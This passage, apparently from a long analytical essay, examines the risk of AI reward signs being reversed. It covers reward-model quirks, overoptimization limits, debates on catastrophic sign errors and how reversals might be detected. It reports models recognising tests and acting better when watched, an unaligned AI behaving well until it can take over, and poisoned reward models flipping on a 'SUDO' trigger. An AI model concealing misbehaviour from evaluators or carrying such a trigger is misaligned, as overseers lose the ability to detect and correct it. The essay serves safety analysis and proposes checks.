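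The same study examined a reward model with about seven billion weights and found several features that lowered its scores. The answer "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than an unrelated statement about Paris and a "yo mama" joke. Repeated text and web addresses also lowered the score. A reader of the study found a likely reason for the web address penalty in the training data, where "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer 940 times and only in the preferred answer 199 times. A reversed version of this model would reward web addresses and admissions of ignorance. However, the model was weak, and a better one would presumably have fewer such quirks.

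Even a good reward model is trained on little data about the worst answers. Labellers mostly compare passable replies from a fluent assistant, which teaches the model to recognise small differences in quality between them. They seldom judge which of two horrific replies is worse, so the model has to extrapolate when it scores such replies.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined that part of the scale directly by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, including pieces of words and computer code.

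Two models from the same developer both ranked "love" near the top but differed greatly at the bottom. The one based on Google's Gemma 2 ranked words for murder and sexual violence lowest, along with slurs. The one based on Meta's Llama 3.2 ranked mostly fragments of code lowest, with ".assertFalse", a software testing command, last of all. If someone reversed both models, the first would rank talk of atrocities highest, while the second would rank broken code highest.

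Both models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think this happened because such words appear unusually often in the unsafe or rejected answers that reward models learn from. A word can therefore score low because of the answers it appeared in during training, even if people don't dread what it refers to.

The models also made finer distinctions among good answers than among bad ones. In eight of the ten, scores rose more steeply with a word's emotional value among positive words than among negative ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that the usual practice of asking labellers which answer is better may contribute to this. When they instead asked the models for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. But many tokens were bad answers to both questions, so the ranking for "worst" wasn't the reverse of the ranking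 for "best". A reversed reward favours bad answers to the question, including meaningless ones.

Small changes of wording can also reorder the scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reversed reward models' preferences by paraphrasing both answers, or by adding a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. A search for the lowest score could therefore end at oddly worded text with ordinary content. The paper also covers a deliberate sign flip, in which an attacker poisons the training data so that the reward model inverts its preferences whenever the prompt contains a trigger such as "SUDO".

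### What strong minimisation finds

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, examined what happens when training pushes a reward model far beyond its data in the normal direction. The study used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its choices. With harder optimisation against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the gold score was itself a model's output, so the result should be applied to human judgement with some caution.

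Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this limit depends on the amount of data. In their simplified model, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With p = 1, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2. Five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by little more than a third.

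The ceiling exists because the comparisons contain no information about responses outside them. If a policy picks one of those responses, its expected reward is the average. Aouad and colleagues consider only policies meant to raise the true reward, but their normal distribution is symmetric, and a comparison identifies the worse response as well as the better one. The same proof therefore limits how far a reversed policy could lower the true reward.

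They tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and plain log M explained 99.0%, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer either formula. Both fit far better than growth in proportion to M. They did not try to minimise the gold score in any run.

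The limit is less reassuring because the theory leaves out pretraining. It treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so learning that people hate one description of torture doesn't help predict how they will rate another. A real reward model starts as a language model and generalises between the two. The theory also uses a normal distribution, which makes extreme outcomes very rare, while the sign-flip argument concerns outcomes far worse than any in the data.

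Still, hard minimisation may well produce nonsense. Most strings far from the training data are meaningless, and a search for the lowest score will find whichever of them the reward model rates worst. Rare tokens may be especially likely to appear, since Christian and colleagues found that common words scored higher in eight of the ten models. People dislike gibberish too, so a low score for it is correct, unlike the mistaken high scores at the top of the scale.

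This protection disappears when something keeps the model's text fluent, as the KL penalty probably did in the GPT-2 accident. A reversed reward may therefore do more harm at a moderate strength, where the model no longer gives its ordinary answers but still writes fluently.

### When developers mark the worst outputs

The GPT-2 accident is also a counterexample to the claim that reward models don't clearly identify the worst outputs. The labellers had specific instructions never to choose sexually explicit text, so the reward model's training data contained clear evidence about one kind of very bad output. The Gemma-based model in Christian and colleagues' study may be a similar case, since they attribute its lowest scores to harmlessness training.

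Safety work tends to give reward models data on harmful outputs that they would otherwise lack, because developers who worry about a particular kind of output collect examples of it and have labellers reject them. If the reward is later reversed, it can accurately steer training toward that kind of output. This is a small-scale version of the rise in near-miss risk that Tomasik describes, and it requires only one well-documented prohibition rather than a complete theory of human values.

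A prohibition can rule out a whole category without ranking the things in it. The lowest-scoring words that Christian and colleagues list for the Gemma-based model all fall between −9.25 and −9.63, and they include "pathologist" as well as "massacres" and "killers". Reversing those scores would make the model talk about death and violence, but with little preference for the worst of it.

Yudkowsky's single label works the same way. It wouldn't have prevented the GPT-2 accident, because the reversed training only had to reach the forbidden category, but it could limit how bad the outputs become within that category. Developers could apply it by having labellers reject every forbidden answer without asking which of two is worse, although the reward model might still rank those answers using what it learned in pretraining.

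## How strong the optimisation is and whether a reversal would be caught

The two remaining premises are that the reversed system optimises hard enough to get near the worst outcome, and that nobody notices in time. LessWrong users argued about both in 2020, after Anirandis, a pseudonymous user, asked whether the GPT-2 accident made a catastrophic sign error more likely than people had assumed. Some replies depended on guesses about how developers would build powerful AI, and one of those guesses now looks less plausible than it did then.

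### One in a million or one in thirty thousand

OpenAI's researchers slept through the whole sign-flipped run, and the model was too weak to do any damage in the meantime. The accident therefore supports one reply's claim that such a system wouldn't learn fast enough to stop people from turning it off. It doesn't support the reply's other claim, that people would intervene promptly, for which the reply cited OpenAI as an example.

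Participants then put numbers on the risk:

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | A system that starts with no knowledge, trained on the negated objective, kills everyone before people notice a problem |
| About 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten | One participant's rough guess at the original worry before reading the replies |
| About 1 in 30,000 | The same participant's guess afterwards |

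The estimates cover different events, and the lowest applies only to systems that start from nothing. Its author would have given a lower figure but distrusted very small probabilities in general, and would have assigned about the same probability to a mugger's claim to be God. On that view, nobody should act on the figure. Another participant replied that an estimate of one in a million could have a more concrete basis, because this bug had already happened once at a major AI company.

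That precedent bears on only one part of the estimate:

P(catastrophe) = P(sign error) × P(catastrophe if there is a sign error)

The GPT-2 accident is evidence that the first factor, the chance of a sign error, isn't tiny. But even if a sign error were certain, a total probability of 1 in 30,000 would require a second factor of 1 in 30,000, and we can learn little about the second factor from a small model that wrote explicit text overnight. The sceptic accepted this split into two factors and expected the bug to happen again, but without much effect on the world.

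They also disagreed about what to do. A sign error is an ordinary bug, and an extra hour reading the code might have caught OpenAI's. The sceptic thought that a campaign to warn AI researchers about such errors would mostly persuade them that people worried about AI were cranks, and that this harm would outweigh the benefit even if the risk were 1 in 30,000.

### Blank slates and slotted-in goals

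The one-in-a-million estimate applies to training from random weights, which the sceptic called a blank slate. Suppose a simulated robot starts this way and gets a point for every second it stays on its feet. If the reward is negated, the robot does best by falling over at once, so it never learns to balance and can't walk across a room and break something. The sceptic had negated rewards by mistake many times, and the system usually learned nothing.

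The sceptic took the bug more seriously for a system that already had extensive knowledge of the world and then had a goal "slotted in" as code, which it would interpret literally. But the sceptic doubted that anyone would build AI this way.

Whether a reversed system could hide depended on the same distinction. Someone asked if it might behave well during training and turn on people later. The answer was that deception takes skills, which take time to develop in training. A system could deceive from the start only if it had its capabilities before its goal, which seemed an unlikely way to build one. Anirandis, who recalled asking the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah this question, came to agree that a reversal would survive training only if the system was already smart enough to think about concealment.

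Developers now give a model most of its capabilities before they start rewarding it. During pretraining, a language model learns to write and picks up a good deal about deception. Even the GPT-2 model in the accident had been pretrained, which is why it could write fluent obscenities instead of failing to learn. So the comforting estimate doesn't apply to the training that now follows pretraining.

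The slotted-in case doesn't fit well either. Fine-tuning makes many small changes to the model's tendencies rather than giving it a goal to interpret. For most of a reversed run, the model would have a mixture of old and new tendencies, so it would go through a period of odd behaviour. The classical agent has no such period because it has the whole of −V from the moment of the error.

In much of today's reinforcement learning, a model also learns its skills and its goal at the same time. It learns to work through a long programming task because training rewards finished programs. If that reward had the wrong sign from the start, the model would never learn to do this. One participant in 2020 imagined a successor to GPT-2 that wrote programs, and predicted that reversing its reward would make it produce garbage. The collapse that Rad and colleagues saw is consistent with this prediction, although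 their test couldn't distinguish garbage from sabotage.

The order of the training stages matters more than whether pretraining took place. The closest case to a slotted-in goal would be a model that finished its training on long tasks with the correct sign, then went through a final stage of preference training with the wrong sign. It would already have all its skills when the reversed stage began, though it might lose some during that stage.

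Another reason the sceptic didn't worry about slotted-in goals was that people couldn't specify a good goal, and a sign error would be a special case of that larger failure. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), an opinion piece on LessWrong, argues that people can now convey their intentions and preferences to a computer, which nobody could do ten years ago, and that the field hasn't revised its older arguments accordingly. Conveying values to a model doesn't make it adopt them. But to the extent that the claim is right, it weakens the sceptic's reply, because a sign error does the most harm when the goal is accurate.

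### Two meanings of limited optimisation

The claim that current systems optimise only to a limited extent can refer to training or to deployment. In training, the number of updates, the outputs the model happens to try, and any KL penalty limit how far the model can move from its starting point. A deployed agent is limited by how many options it considers, how consistently it chooses among them, how many steps it takes, and what it has access to. These two sets of limits can vary independently, so a lightly trained model could still take thousands of steps, and a heavily trained one might only write short poems.

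Limits on how far training can move a model have loosened. DAPO, a training recipe ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, omits the KL penalty because its developers expect a model that learns long reasoning to move far from its starting point. Removing the penalty doesn't by itself show that models do move far. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but that the starting models solved more problems than the trained ones when both had very many attempts. This suggests that training mostly makes models more likely to give good answers they could already produce.

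Nvidia researchers disputed this later in the year with a method called ProRL, which trains for longer on more varied tasks. Their models solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. ProRL keeps a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. If the reward were reversed, each replacement would remove the penalty's pull towards the original model, as repeated rounds of training do.

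Consistency matters for a deployed agent. Suppose the agent makes 100 decisions with ten options each, and the options' effects on people are independent, add up, and have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent chooses at random, its total effect has a standard deviation of 10.

| How the agent chooses | Expected total | Standard deviations below average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
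| The worst option every time | −154 | 15.4 |
| The worst option in 20 decisions, at random in the rest | −31 | 3.1 |
| The worst option in 60 decisions, the best in 40 | −31 | 3.1 |
| The worst of a million complete plans drawn at random | −49 | 4.9 |

An agent that picks the worst of ten options every time does three times as much harm as one that searches through a million random plans. The third row resembles the models trained on insecure code, which gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time and so would do only a fifth as much harm as a consistent minimiser. But the example leaves out irreversible steps. If one of the hundred decisions could release a pathogen, even an inconsistent agent would be dangerous.

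The fourth premise therefore depends largely on whether agents pursue goals consistently over long tasks. Arike and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving language-model agents a goal and then exposing them to competing pressures. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Newer agents complete much longer tasks, which would be difficult if they kept losing track of the goal.

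But these agents got their goals from written instructions. A model can be very good at following its instructions without having any lasting goal of its own, in which case its consistency comes from the instructions. Reversing its character would produce a consistent minimiser only if the new character were as persistent as an assigned task, and the misaligned models tested so far haven't been that persistent.

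Some sign errors would weaken the optimisation. A learning system may get a bonus for trying new strategies, because otherwise it settles too early on the first one that works. A participant in the 2020 discussions pointed out that a system with the sign of this bonus reversed would effectively disable itself, because it would avoid anything new, including new ways to repair itself or to stop people from turning it off. Another participant thought it unlikely that anyone would train a single network and put it in charge of the economy, and expected many interlocking systems instead. A reversed system would then have to overcome the others, unless they shared the faulty component.

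### Detection depends on when the sign changes

| When the reversal happens | What the system can already do | What ordinary evaluations would show |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Little | Failure on almost everything |
| Late in training | Nearly everything the finished model can | Worse answers, unless the model recognises the tests and hides |
| After deployment | Everything | Nothing, because the evaluations came first |
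| Only in rare contexts | Everything | Probably nothing |

An early reversal is easy to see, but it may not show up on the reward chart, which developers watch most. If the code negates the reward before recording it, the recorded reward rises steadily as the model gets worse, just as it would in a successful run. To catch the reversal, someone has to read the outputs or run a test that doesn't share the faulty code. This may not happen in time, because some runs are quick and developers rarely pause a run overnight, when idle computers would be expensive. One participant in the 2020 discussions recalled that AlphaZero had trained in about two hours, and imagined an engineer on a larger project who commits a change and takes a short break.

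Anirandis argued that an AI project careful enough to get human values right would be very unlikely to miss a system that did the opposite of what its designers intended. The reply was that organisations with careful developers, automated tests and sanity checks still have disasters, because each safeguard sometimes fails and eventually they all fail at once. That is true of complex systems in general, but a total reversal is far easier to notice than most faults. For example, users would notice without a specialised test if an assistant insulted everyone who greeted it.

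A reversal late in training is more worrying, since the model might be capable of hiding it. But reversed training works against concealment, because a model that behaved well to avoid suspicion would score badly under the reversed reward, and training would push it towards open misconduct. To stay hidden, it would have to distinguish tests from training and behave well only in tests. It would also have to be inclined to hide the reversal while it still had some of its original values.

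This holds only for behaviour that the reward model scores. For example, if developers reversed a reward for short answers, the training would give little direct information about the model's behaviour in a week-long task, which would depend on how the change generalised.

Most models have no active reward to reverse after deployment, so the danger at that stage is in systems that keep learning. In an example that Anirandis quotes from Gwern, a programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false flag in a database but doesn't update all the programs that read it. A system that learns continuously from that database then starts to lower the number it was supposed to raise. Anirandis came to think this was more likely than a reversal that survives from training until release. Others thought training was still the more dangerous period, because that is when a system learns most and has the most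 computing power.

A reversal would be easier to catch in Gwern's example because the company starts with a working product. It knows what normal figures look like, and customers complain. But if its monitoring software reads the same flag, the dashboard may show the reversal as an improvement.

Ordinary evaluations are least likely to catch a reversal that appears only in rare contexts, like the Terminator model's switch when it was told that the year was 1984. If a context turns up at random in a share q of prompts, N test prompts will miss it altogether with probability

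(1 − q)^N

If a reversal occurs only in a context found in one of every 100,000 prompts, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 test prompts will all miss it. A product that answers ten million prompts a day would meet that context about a hundred times daily. If all 10,000 tests pass, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Searching for triggers can work better than testing more ordinary prompts, but evaluators first have to imagine the right kind of trigger.

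### Models that recognise a test

One such trigger is the model's belief that nobody is testing it. Shah, in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, explains that good behaviour doesn't prove an AI is aligned, because an unaligned AI may also behave well while that is useful, until it is strong enough to take over. The direct test would be to give the AI enough power to take over and watch what it does. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers rely on substitutes.

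Models can often recognise those substitutes. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked language models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported on training meant to reduce covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. After the training, the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this belief made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet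 4.5 the same year, the model misbehaved more in some settings when researchers suppressed internal directions associated with being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 0.2% of them, and can still find the problem by running ten times as many. If it recognises every test, running more won't reveal the problem. Models from 2025 fell well short of recognising every test, though newer ones are presumably better at it.

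None of these experiments involved a reversed model, and detecting a test helps a reversed model avoid being caught only if it then conceals its behaviour. A model that has only learned to act like a villain may threaten the examiner even when it detects a test. Most of the misaligned models in the fine-tuning experiments were easy to catch for this reason. Evaluation awareness would matter much more in a capable agent with a lasting goal, which is the only kind of system that would satisfy the fourth premise.

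A participant in the 2020 discussions joked that a "good news" headline saying AGI seems to align itself whatever the sign of its utility function would be very bad news. This suggests that developers could check their evaluations by deliberately reversing the reward in a small, isolated copy of a training run and seeing whether the tests detect it. If the reversed copy passes, a pass by the real model is very little evidence that its reward has the right sign.

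### Making the sign matter less

A design could also make detecting a reversal less important. Anirandis quotes Stuart Armstrong's proposal to multiply the utility function by something trivial. Let U rate every future from 0 to 1, and let X be an unimportant feature, such as the colour of a flag, that the agent can easily set to 1 or −1. The agent maximises XU.

| Error | What the agent maximises | What it brings about |
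|---|---|---|
| None | XU | The best future, with X = 1 |
| A minus sign before U, X or the whole product | −XU | The best future, with X = −1 |
| U rates futures upside down, so that it becomes 1 − U | X(1 − U) | The worst future, with X = 1 |

Yudkowsky's surrogate goal, the sheet of paper in U = V + W, protects against a reversal of the whole sum, but as Anirandis notes, it fails if the error reverses only V. Armstrong's product still works if either factor has a stray minus sign. Developers can also detect the error from X = −1 while the agent is still doing good.

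The last row limits how much this would help with a reward model. Suppose developers convert its score r into a number between 0 and 1 with σ(r), and set X to 1 or −1 depending on which of two meaningless marks begins the answer. A stray minus sign in the training code would then produce good answers with the wrong mark. But if somebody had swapped all the preference labels, the reward model would learn −r, and σ(−r) equals 1 − σ(r), so training would produce bad answers with the right mark.

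Developers can easily catch swapped labels with an automatic check. Before each run and at intervals during it, the reward code scores a few answers known to be good and a few known to be terrible, and the run stops if the terrible ones score higher. The check has to use the same reward code as the training run but its own record of which answers are good, because a swap could otherwise reverse both the reward and the check's record.
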